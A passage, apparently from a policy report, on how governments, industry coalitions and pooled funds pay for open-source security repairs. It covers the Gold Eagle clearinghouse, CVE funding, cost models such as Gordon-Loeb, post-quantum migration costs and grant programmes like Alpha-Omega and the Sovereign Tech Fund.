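Three of Akrites' members run their own repair schemes. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell in May 2026, with what Poireault reports is $5 billion in backing. Máirín Duffy, a Red Hat engineer, told him that it serves the company's business customers where the package versions they use are at risk. Chainguard announced Athena in June with the banks JPMorgan and BNY. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, writes in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that Akrites coordinates disclosure, Athena organises findings and Lightwell "sells the fix".

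A paying customer can hold a supplier to a deadline, which nobody can do with a volunteer. Selling repairs also avoids some of the free-riding, because a supplier with a thousand customers can split the cost of a repair among them. The supplier can also repair the old version that a customer still runs.

If the supplier offers the fix upstream and the maintainers accept it, other users benefit too, and the customers have paid for a public good. If the supplier keeps it in its own copy, the fix is a club good, like OpenSSL's patches for premium customers. The licences allow either outcome. Permissive ones, such as MIT's, let a supplier keep its changes private. The GNU General Public License entitles customers who receive the program to its source code, but doesn't require anyone to send a fix upstream.

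Suppliers have reasons both to return fixes to the original project and to keep them private. A private patch needs adapting whenever the original code changes, so returning it saves work later. But exclusive fixes give customers a reason to subscribe. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said at Akrites' launch that without coordination, fixes would fragment across different patches and rival copies of the code. Chainguard's membership of Akrites suggests that it means to return at least some fixes, but doesn't show how many. If the original project has abandoned a version, it may have nobody to accept fixes for it.

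A large customer can protect everyone else at little cost by requiring its supplier, in the contract, to offer each fix upstream within, say, 30 days and to publish how many the maintainers accept. A public funder should insist on such a clause, since it would otherwise be paying for a private product.

Two other groups formed the same summer. A Linux Foundation forum for the financial sector set up the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance in June, and the chip company NVIDIA introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July. With so many groups, a researcher who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell. Lorenc expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

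### Government coordination

A government is an obvious candidate to draw up that flowchart. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told the US Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). AI companies and infrastructure operators could take part voluntarily. The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, officials said it was already receiving and checking reports, and that government and industry engineers would rank and fix the flaws.

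Gold Eagle draws on existing resources that look thin. Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. (Akrites is building on the same software, which may help the two exchange reports.) In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Moussouris said that the centre doesn't have the money for enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months.

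Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists other questions that the launch left open, including who will take part, how officials will choose which software to test, how long participants will keep findings to themselves, whether a software company may warn its own customers, and whether anyone will commit to writing or installing patches. The question about patches matters most for responsibility. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix flaws. A maintainer who had no obligation to users in June therefore still had none in August.

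Companies may also hesitate to report. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warned that a bank submitting vulnerabilities could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share certain information about threats. But *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (Wiley Rein, 3 September 2026) noted that the law would expire at the end of September unless Congress renewed it. A White House official had told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

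Some experts think the government should not have built a new clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were already doing the job well. He added that Congress had given the task of raising awareness of vulnerabilities to CISA, which has since lost staff and partnerships, and that the government should rebuild the agency. Moussouris worries that a single store of unpatched flaws will attract hackers. She also argues that no central body can set one order of repairs that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

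Yet the government knows some things that private coalitions don't, such as which industries foreign hackers mean to sabotage. Lorenc thinks the government has an important role in telling operators about a flaw and what they can do about it. This evidence suggests that Gold Eagle would do best to handle a few nationally important flaws, with enough analysts to follow each one through.

### The shared register of vulnerabilities

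Both the coalitions and the government need a way to tell whether two reports concern the same flaw. For published flaws they use the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, where the OpenSSL bug is listed as CVE-2026-45447. CERT-EU's *CVE* explains that MITRE, an American non-profit, manages the catalogue, while a network of authorised organisations assigns the numbers. Hundreds of organisations share the work, but the money for running the catalogue has come through a single US government contract.

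On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would run out the next day. CISA extended it that night, but only for 11 months, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. By then alternatives were appearing. A member of the CVE board announced plans for a non-profit CVE Foundation to continue MITRE's work, and Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering system. In May, ENISA opened a European vulnerability database.

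CISA still pays for the catalogue, and MITRE still manages it. Brumfield reports in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) that the two renegotiated their contract to remove the looming expiry. Her sources say the programme appears to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. More organisations help govern the programme than fund it. The August *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (CVE Program, 2026) list members from CISA, MITRE, GitHub and several security companies.

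A protected budget line makes another sudden funding crisis less likely, but the catalogue still depends on one government. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, DiMolfetta reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting.

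The quality of the catalogue's data is in doubt, as well as its funding. CISA published a plan in September to improve the data, but experts told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that the plan neglected the identifiers that show which software a flaw affects. They also objected that CISA had not released its baseline figures, which outsiders need to tell whether the data improve.

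A rival catalogue would partly protect against funding stopping again. But if two catalogues number the same flaw differently, someone has to match the entries, and a hospital's scanning software may miss a warning. It would probably be better to keep one numbering scheme, store complete copies of the catalogue in several places, and have a second funder ready to take over.

### A procedure for funders

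Before making a grant, a funder can work through five steps. The example is xz as it stood in early 2022.

1. **Name the system.** Record the project, the versions in use and the places from which computers download them. For xz, these included Collin's own releases and the copies that Debian, Fedora and others distributed.
2. **Name its users.** Start with those whose failure would harm other people most, and ask their suppliers for lists of components. Most users of xz had it only because it came with their operating system.
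3. **Find out who can change it.** List everyone who can accept a change or publish a release, and ask how much time they have. At xz the answer was one tired volunteer.
4. **Establish who must act.** OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from an industry body for open-source security, divides the work sensibly: maintainers release fixes, vendors put them into products and operators install them. Write down what binds each of them, whether a law, a contract or only goodwill. Collin had only goodwill.
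5. **Decide who acts if they do not.** Choose an organisation in advance and give it a budget, a clear trigger and a way to reach users. The trigger might be 14 days without a reply to a confirmed serious flaw. For a maintainer who still replies but is struggling, as Collin was, the same organisation should offer a named colleague long before any deadline passes.

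## Working out how much to spend

An organisation that agrees to step in for an absent maintainer needs a budget, and the standard rule for setting one comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. Spending on a public good should rise until the last dollar brings benefits worth one dollar, added up over everyone who gains. If MB₁ to MBₙ are the benefits that n people get from one more dollar of spending, the right amount is where

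MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = 1

Suppose 200 firms share a library. The first $100,000 of code review saves each firm $3,000, the second saves $1,500, the third $600 and the fourth $200. These four blocks are worth $600,000, $300,000, $120,000 and $40,000 to the whole group, so the group should buy only the first three. A firm acting alone would buy none, because even the first block would save it only $3,000.

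All four blocks together would cost $400,000 and save $1.06 million. The overall return looks good even though the fourth block loses $60,000, so a funder deciding how much to spend needs to know what the next block would add.

Tax-funded spending should stop sooner, because taxes discourage some work and investment. If raising $100,000 costs the economy $130,000, the third block is no longer worthwhile. Samuelson's condition also does not determine who pays. The economist Erik Lindahl had proposed charging people according to what they gain from one more unit of the good, but this gives them a reason to understate their gain.

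### What one firm would spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the best-known model of a single firm's security budget in 2002. It uses four quantities:

- ℓ is the firm's loss if a breach happens
- v is the probability of a breach without extra spending
- z is the extra spending on security
- S(z, v) is the probability of a breach after that spending

The firm chooses z to maximise (v − S(z, v)) × ℓ − z, which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before. They worked with two classes of breach function:

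- S = v / (αz + 1)^β
- S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β describe how much protection a dollar buys. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates the result that, for both classes, the best investment never exceeds 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss v × ℓ.

A firm with an expected loss of $1 million should therefore spend at most about $368,000, and often less. For example, suppose the first function applies with β = 1, and spending $250,000 halves the chance of a breach (α is then 4 per million dollars). The firm should stop at $250,000, because each further dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

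Now suppose the firm is a clinic, and a breach would also harm its patients, whose expected loss is $3 million. The clinic counts only its own loss, so it still spends $250,000.

| | Clinic's own choice | Best for clinic and patients together |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| Clinic's remaining expected loss | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Patients' remaining expected loss | $1,500,000 | $750,000 |
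| Total cost | $2,250,000 | $1,750,000 |

The better budget is twice the maximum the 37 per cent rule allows, so a clinic can follow the rule perfectly and still leave its patients badly protected. The extra $500,000 would save the clinic $250,000, so a grant of slightly more than $250,000 would persuade it to pay the rest of the extra amount, provided it receives the grant only if total spending reaches $750,000.

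The gap widens when protection is more expensive. If halving the chance of a breach costs $1 million instead of $250,000, the clinic is best off spending nothing, while the amount that is best for everyone rises to $1 million. A funder therefore cannot conclude that security spending would be wasted just because an organisation spends nothing on it.

The most exposed system should not always get the most money. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) points out that, with the second breach function, protection becomes extremely expensive as v approaches 1, while a system that is already fairly safe may not justify further spending. Replacing an extremely exposed system may be cheaper than defending it.

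### Where the 37 per cent limit fails

Gordon and Loeb proved their limit for two classes of breach function, but it does not hold for every breach function. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool that uses the model, mentions a counterexample by Jan Willemson. In 2006 he constructed a breach function for which the best investment reaches 50 per cent of the expected loss. By slightly relaxing the original assumptions, he brought the figure close to 100 per cent.

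Suppose a water utility has an expected loss of $1 million from an old controller. Replacing the controller for $900,000 would remove the whole risk, but replacing half of it would achieve nothing. The utility should spend the $900,000, because the lower limit depends on returns declining gradually, which doesn't happen here.

The original model also leaves out the attacker's choices. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also weighs costs and gains. The defender may then do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss, and the Gordon-Loeb figure is too low for broad ranges of initial vulnerability. The 37 per cent figure is therefore a useful check for a firm facing steady, ordinary risks, but a poor ceiling for one that a determined attacker has targeted.

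### What open-source software is worth

In a Harvard Business School working paper, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the value of widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion on the supply side and $8.8 trillion on the demand side (abstract quoted in Willison, 2025).

The smaller figure is the cost of writing the software again once. In Whitacre (2024), *questioning the value of open source software*, Nagle explains it by imagining that someone deleted all the most widely used packages and society had to replace them. The larger, demand-side figure is the cost if open source did not exist and every firm using a package had to build its own. The three economists estimated that firms would then spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now. The demand-side figure depends heavily on the assumptions, and the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source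 Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

Whitacre, then at the software company Sentry, called the paper fundamentally flawed but helpful in parts. He also noted that the Linux Foundation sponsored it. One reason for caution is that firms without open source would probably buy or share many packages rather than each write their own.

Neither figure would be a security budget, even if both were exact. Two libraries that would each cost $2 million to rewrite count equally towards the $4.15 billion, but if experts reviewed one last year and nobody has reviewed the other for a decade, the second needs far more work. The $8.8 trillion measures what users would lose if all the software vanished, whereas a funder has to know how much damage another year of review would prevent. That figure does show that users have a great deal at stake, which helps in asking them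 for money.

### Preparing vaccine factories before a pandemic

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) came closer to what a funder needs, because it estimated the cost of a particular programme and compared the programme with waiting. The programme would cost $60 billion up front for vaccine factories and supplies, then $5 billion a year. The world could then make enough vaccine for 70 per cent of its population within six months of a new virus appearing.

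Severe pandemics are so rare that a few decades of records give little indication of how often to expect them. In *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (2022), Glennerster, Snyder and Tan therefore started from data on epidemics since 1600, in which earlier researchers had found a stable relationship between smaller and larger outbreaks. They combined the expected frequency and severity of pandemics with estimates of deaths, lost output and lost schooling. They estimated that future pandemics will cost the world nearly $18 trillion in present value, or over $700 billion a year, and that the programme would leave the world more than $500 billion better off than if it waited for a pandemic before investing.

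By rough arithmetic, the programme's benefits would still cover its cost if they were a third as large as estimated. The two loss figures imply a discount rate of about 4 per cent. At that rate, paying $5 billion a year for ever costs about $125 billion in today's money, so the whole programme costs about $185 billion and its benefits come to at least $685 billion. Those benefits are only about 4 per cent of the expected losses.

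The estimate is good evidence for spending on vaccine capacity, but weaker evidence for spending exactly $60 billion. A $40 billion programme might bring most of the benefit, or an $80 billion one might add more than its extra cost. Historical epidemics also cannot show how often someone might release an engineered pathogen. If AI makes such a release more likely, the benefits of preparing will be larger than estimated.

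A country that builds capacity gets the first doses from it, so governments have more reason to act alone than the 200 firms had. Glennerster and colleagues estimate the gain from a US-only programme at over $60 billion. A joint global programme would be the most efficient, according to the University of Chicago, but most countries would gain substantially by acting alone. For Brazil, the net benefit would be $57 a person.

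### Replacing the government's encryption

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects today's communications. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics to resist such an attack. In its *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024), the White House's Office of Management and Budget estimated that moving federal systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, in 2024 dollars.

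Agencies list the vulnerable encryption on their high-priority systems each year and estimate the cost of replacing it. OMB called their first estimates a rough order of magnitude. The national cyber director's office used the agencies' estimates to project the total cost. A significant part of it is for replacing equipment that cannot run the new encryption. The total covers only high-priority systems and excludes national security systems, such as classified networks. Other officials were preparing separate estimates for those.

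GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reported that none of 24 large agencies had fully carried out the preparatory steps, partly because agencies lacked expertise and a process for working out how much funding they needed. GAO, the government's auditor, had completed the original, non-public version in September 2025, so some agencies may have improved since.

The $7.1 billion is also only a cost estimate. The government had already decided to do the migration and needed to know what it would cost, and the estimate can help Congress budget for it. It can't show whether a faster or slower migration would be better value, because nobody compared the last dollar spent with the damage it would prevent.

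The timetable has since tightened twice. In June, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) set deadlines for agencies to protect priority systems, with the exchange of encryption keys due by the end of 2030 and digital signatures in 2031. The remaining systems have until 2035. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. But both now plan to complete their own migrations in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

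Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST, the federal standards agency, will soon set earlier dates for retiring the old methods. This will probably raise the federal bill and bring more of it into the next few years. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration costs far more than a planned one and can take important systems down.

Some of the extra cost comes from scrapping devices before they wear out. In an invented example, an agency has 1,000 devices that cannot run the new encryption. Each costs $10,000 and lasts ten years, and 100 reach the end of their lives every year. With ten years to migrate, the agency buys compatible replacements on schedule. With four years, it has to scrap 600 devices an average of three and a half years early, which wastes $2.1 million. With two years, it has to scrap 800 devices an average of four and a half years early, which wastes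 $3.6 million. That expense may still be sensible if the danger is high enough, but most people who must set budgets cannot judge whether it is, because the companies have not named the affected algorithms.

The most urgent official request concerns systems not included in the $7.1 billion. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move.

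Outside the federal government, the owner of each system mostly pays. The Office of the National Cyber Director, NSA, and CISA said in a joint statement on 2 December that companies in critical sectors are responsible for providing secure services, and promised them more engagement and support. An earlier GAO review found that the national strategy aimed to "encourage" the rest of the economy to prepare. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, said they were working to help others make the transition.

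Many small organisations will get the new encryption through ordinary updates to browsers and cloud services, at their suppliers' expense. A hospital with old equipment that cannot accept the update has to buy new equipment or stay exposed. Its delay can also cost its partners money. OMB warns that a system using only the new methods may fail to connect to one that has not switched, so partners have to keep the old methods running until the hospital catches up. They may therefore find it worthwhile to help pay for the new equipment.

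### When fixes get cheaper

The total cost of repairs is the cost per fix multiplied by the number of fixes worth making. A fix is worth making if it costs less than the damage it prevents, counting damage to everyone. AI can lower the cost per fix and raise the number of fixes worth making.

In a hypothetical example, a body of shared software contains 100 serious flaws with expected damage of $200,000 each, 900 moderate flaws at $20,000 each, and 9,000 minor flaws at $2,000 each.

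| | Before AI | AI makes finding cheap | AI makes repair cheap too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding one flaw | $35,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of checking, patching and installing | $15,000 | $15,000 | $500 |
| Fixes worth making | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total spending | $5 million | $16 million | $15 million |
| Part spent after discovery | $1.5 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| Damage prevented | $20 million | $38 million | $56 million |

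When only finding flaws gets cheaper, the cost per fix falls by about two thirds, but the right total budget more than triples. Spending on finding flaws shrinks from $3.5 million to $1 million, while spending on all the later steps grows tenfold. Late 2026 looks most like this middle case, because repairs lag far behind discoveries. A funder who cut the whole budget because scanning had become cheap would make a serious mistake.

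Total spending does not have to keep rising. Once all 10,000 flaws are worth fixing, any further fall in the cost of a fix saves money. At $400 a fix, the bill would be $4 million, less than before AI. The table also assumes that people can look for the most damaging flaws first. A scanner that cannot tell damaging flaws from minor ones would also find the 9,000 minor flaws, adding $9 million in the middle case for flaws that are not worth repairing at $15,000 each.

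Attackers' use of AI can raise the right budget even if defenders' costs stay the same. If better attack tools tripled the expected damage from each flaw, each moderate flaw would have an expected damage of $60,000 and would be worth fixing at the old price of $50,000. The right budget would then rise from $5 million to $50 million.

Because nobody has a reliable list of undiscovered flaws ranked by the damage they would do, a funder can pay for repairs in batches, starting with the flaws that look most dangerous. After each batch, the funder can estimate how much damage the least valuable fixes prevented. If those fixes prevented less damage than they cost, the next batch should wait until repairs become cheaper or attacks more likely.

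## Funding open-source security through governments and pooled industry funds

Funders have rarely paid steadily for open-source repairs, and most of the large sums have followed a security scare. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within three weeks the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each promised it $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and funded neglected tools such as the email-encryption program GnuPG.

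This helped projects whose security had already caused concern. Log4j was not one of them, and volunteers were still maintaining it when a serious flaw was disclosed in December 2021. OpenSSF, the industry body that had replaced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, responded in May 2022 with a mobilisation plan. It listed ten kinds of work, from training developers to signing software releases, at a cost of about $150 million over two years. Six companies initially pledged over $30 million.

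Parts of the plan went ahead on a smaller scale. It had called for outside reviews of up to 200 critical components a year. In 2025 Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation's grant-making fund, completed over 60 audits and other engagements, according to OpenSSF (2026). Alpha-Omega granted about $20 million over its first four years, while the plan had called for $150 million over two years.

The opening pledge in 2022 was a fifth of the target. In April 2026, the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, similarly announced a $10 million AI initiative with $1.75 million in hand, according to Alpha-Omega. A project that hires staff based on the announced total may have to lay them off if the rest of the money doesn't arrive.

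### Germany as a customer

Germany began funding shared software in 2022, without waiting for a flaw in a particular project. Its Sovereign Tech Fund is part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, a subsidiary of the federal innovation agency SPRIND. The Fund contracts recipients to carry out defined tasks.

The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Fund* requires that the work cost more than €50,000, that the results be open-source, and that no other public body fund the same activities. Reviewers ask how many other technologies use the software, which important sectors rely on it, and whether the project's community trusts the applicants. They also ask whether anyone else is already funding the work, which guards against crowding out other funders. The Fund turns down prototypes and, for now, applications such as messaging apps. Its contracts cover both development and maintenance.

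The €50,000 minimum saves paperwork but excludes a maintainer who needs €8,000 to make a release process safer. The process is also slow, with up to ten weeks for the first reviews, up to eight for defining the work and consulting outside experts, and up to eight more for legal checks and the contract.

According to heise online's *Budget 2025*, a parliamentary committee had voted to add almost €3.4 million to the €15 million planned for the Fund in 2025. But parliament did not pass the budget before the election, so the agency warned applicants that decisions might take several extra months. *Kein Moos für Open Source* (Menhard, 2026) reports that experts see little money for open source in the government's draft budget for 2027, and no strategy for spending it.

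By June 2026 the Fund had put over €24.6 million into more than 60 projects, according to *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development* (Nestor, 2026). The recipients include the foundations behind Python and OpenStreetMap. These totals don't measure how many flaws the contracts removed, or how much of the work volunteers would have done anyway.

### A European fund, so far a pilot

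The German agency surveyed more than 500 maintainers and found that a third received no pay, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025). The same article described a proposal for an EU Sovereign Tech Fund with at least €350 million over seven years. At €50 million a year, it would be nearly three times the size of the German fund the committee voted for. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) repeated the request in May.

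The EU's Next Generation Internet programme has spent about €190 million on small grants to more than 1,700 projects since 2018, according to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). About 74 per cent of the projects continued after their first grant, but only 32 per cent secured renewed or additional funding. Many of those that continued without it presumably rely on unpaid work or money from elsewhere. The Commission concedes that the €800 million it allocated to open source in its current long-term budget lacked a strategic focus on keeping projects going.

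In June 2026 the Commission therefore proposed an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to pay for the upkeep and security of essential components. The EU agency ENISA would help list the most exposed ones. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, thinks the instrument could fill the gap together with a planned EU competitiveness fund. The whole strategy is meant to mobilise €2 billion over seven years, but that sum must also cover other aims, such as helping start-ups. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), from a European free-software association, warns that success will depend on binding rules and long-term funding.

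Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has begun running a pilot for an EU Sovereign Tech Fund and shares the cost with the EU. In its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* (2026), the agency asked developers worldwide to name one to three important projects by 30 November, and said that naming a project was not an application. So the pilot's priorities were still unsettled at the start of December 2026.

Two features of the Commission's design could cause problems. The Commission plans to track the share of listed components that receive support, but that share would reach 100 per cent even if each component received only a token €5,000. It also wants the instrument to let Europe fork projects, or continue them as separate versions. This would be useful if a foreign supplier cut off access, but a fork needs its own maintainers, and money spent on them does nothing for the original that everyone else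 runs.

### DARPA's prize for automatic repair

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for results instead of hours in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. Seven small companies received $1 million each to take part, seven semi-finalists won $2 million each, and the top three teams in the final shared $8.5 million.

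The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew the right answers and could score thousands of attempts automatically. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and wrote patches for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 a task, which covers running the systems but not building them or the time a maintainer needs to review a patch.

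Prizes suit work whose result a judge can test, because the sponsor doesn't have to guess which team will succeed, but they are much less suited to upkeep. DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software, and offered another $1.4 million for putting them to use in programs that critical infrastructure depends on. After that, the tools still need maintainers. The security firm Trail of Bits, which came second, maintains its system, Buttercup. But a team that has collected its prize can stop at any time, so a hospital group that wants to rely on such a tool in 2029 needs someone under contract to update it.

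### What the pooled funds bought

Alpha-Omega started in 2022 with money from Google and Microsoft. On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google's parent company owns Google DeepMind, so the seven funders belong to five corporate groups. If one group stopped contributing, the pool could lose a large part of its income.

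The sum is about twice the $5.8 million that Alpha-Omega spent in 2025. It is mainly meant to help maintainers deal with the large number of AI-generated reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said in the announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem, and that OpenSSF could actively help maintainers sort the reports.

The German fund invites applications, whereas Alpha-Omega concentrates on organisations that can protect many projects at once, such as programming-language foundations and package registries (the services from which developers download libraries). In 2022, for example, it gave $460,000 to the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, and the foundation hired full-time security engineers. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Grantee Outcomes by Investment* reports that the engineers built scanners for malicious packages and, after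 discovering that Rust had no separate backup of critical data, began copying its releases to other servers.

They also compared published Rust packages with their public source code and found no malicious differences in popular packages. The xz attacker had hidden part of the backdoor in such a difference, so the check was valuable, and no single package's maintainer could have done it for everyone. Rust was still gaining staff in September 2026, when its foundation announced an engineer to improve how it distributes software.

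Other grants pay engineers to handle incoming reports. Drupal, a system for running websites, handled 256 security advisories in five months with such a grant, according to Alpha-Omega. A project that applied to the German fund at the start of such a surge would typically still be waiting for a contract five months later.

Money also concentrates in organisations that are already able to attract it. Zorz reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024 and the Apache Software Foundation $2.4 million. This comparison exaggerates the gap in security funding, because the Linux Foundation's income also pays for events, training and hundreds of projects. Still, a fund that waits for well-prepared proposals will tend to favour applicants with staff to write them.

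GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund supports much smaller recipients. It began in late 2024 and gives each project $10,000, three weeks of security training, and follow-up over a year. GitHub reported that the first 71 projects fixed more than 1,100 vulnerabilities found by its code scanner and dealt with 176 leaked passwords or keys. By early 2026 the fund had reached 138 projects.

The 1,100 fixes are hard to compare with the 52 that OpenSSF reports from its own security engagements in 2025, because a scanner's warnings range from trivial to serious and a specialist may spend weeks on one hard flaw. GitHub also has a commercial reason to teach maintainers to use its security features. The programme probably left many of the projects safer, but the number of fixes doesn't measure how much safer.

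### Many small grants or a few large ones

The programmes differ enormously in what they give each project.

| Programme | Total and number of projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's fund, to early 2026 | $1.38 million, 138 | $10,000 |
| OpenSSF technical grants, 2025 | $660,000, 14 | $47,000 |
| Next Generation Internet, since 2018 | €190 million, 1,700 | €110,000 |
| Sovereign Tech Fund, to June 2026 | €24.6 million, 60 | €410,000 |
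| Alpha-Omega, 2025 | $5.8 million, 14 | $414,000 |

Ten thousand dollars can persuade a volunteer to spend three weeks turning on two-step logins, removing leaked keys and writing instructions for people who report flaws. Each project only has to do these jobs once, and 40 projects can do them for the price of one Alpha-Omega grant. Ten thousand dollars can't pay for a second maintainer, though, so a project like xz would benefit more from a large grant over several years than from training.

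### Audits need someone to act on them

An audit is easy to fund because it has a fixed price, an end date and a report. In 2024 Alpha-Omega paid for Trail of Bits to examine RubyGems.org, the registry for the programming language Ruby. The auditors reported 33 issues, including one of high severity and seven of medium severity. The team at Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs the registry, started on each issue as it arrived. One important finding was that changes to the live service did not need a second person's approval, and the team planned to address this the following year.

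Without such a team, the same audit would have produced only a list of issues to fix. Suppose, using invented figures, that a funder has $400,000. An audit costs $50,000 and finds 33 issues, each issue takes two days to fix, and an engineer costs $200,000 for 220 working days. The funder could buy eight audits, which would find 264 issues and leave volunteers with 528 days of work. Or it could buy three audits and hire one engineer, who would need 198 days to fix all 99 issues. It could then use the remaining $50,000 to pay an outsider to check the repairs.

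Audits are still worth buying for important code that outsiders have never examined. Hex, a package registry with 15 billion downloads, had its first comprehensive external audit only with Alpha-Omega's help. But an audit covers only part of the code at one moment, and PHP had been audited before its serious flaws of October 2026.

Short grants can end before the work is finished. In October 2024 Alpha-Omega gave Jenkins, a tool that builds and tests software, a three-month grant to block a common kind of attack on its web pages. The developers updated more than 40 plug-ins and opened over 800 tickets to track related problems, but the project still had to ask users to test the stricter security setting and help modernise plug-ins.

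A new security engineer needs time to learn the code and later to hand over the work, however long the post lasts. If these take two months and one month, a six-month post yields three months of full work. A two-year post costs four times as much but yields 21 months, or seven times the work. It also gives the other maintainers time to decide whether they trust the newcomer.

Review is now the bottleneck, so a funder with a limited budget should pay reviewers first. Paying for more code may help least. Gooding (2026) reports in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* that ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript programs for mistakes, ended its program for paying contributors in November.

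### Named projects or whole dependency chains

Most grants go to well-known projects. But Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data processing, depends directly or indirectly on more than 700 other packages, and a flaw in any of them might reach its users. In 2024 Alpha-Omega paid the Airflow team to work on the security of those packages.

The team combined public data about the packages into a health check and chose 16 projects to approach first, with suggestions such as protecting their release process against tampering. By the end of the year, seven had replied, and most of those were willing to accept improvements. Separately, a partner company found 16 potential security issues, and the packages' maintainers responded to all of them, though often only after someone from Airflow had followed up. Alpha-Omega concludes that maintainers ignore many automated reports but listen to people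 whose projects depend on theirs. Many maintainers wanted attention, feedback and contributions more than money.

At 16 projects in five months, the team would need about 18 years to reach all 700. It hopes to speed things up by sharing its tools and persuading maintainers of the larger packages to approach the maintainers of their dependencies, with smaller grants passed down the chain. Many large packages share dependencies, so these efforts would overlap. Until the work speeds up, a funder gets more by choosing the few packages that are both widely used and thinly staffed than by trying to cover the whole chain.

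### The case for making users pay

A company that earns money from a library could pay the library's maintainer as it pays its other suppliers. People who prefer this to subsidies point out that a contract sets a deadline for repairs and gives the maintainer an income that doesn't depend on a grant committee. For example, Geomys, a firm founded by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, collects retainers from companies and employs professional maintainers for several projects in the Go programming language.

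Subsidies may also let rich users of open-source software avoid paying their share. GitHub helped pay for the study behind the EU fund proposal, according to OpenForum Europe. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, is among the companies that would gain if taxpayers paid more of the cost. That is a reason to ask what the companies will contribute, though it does not make the study wrong.

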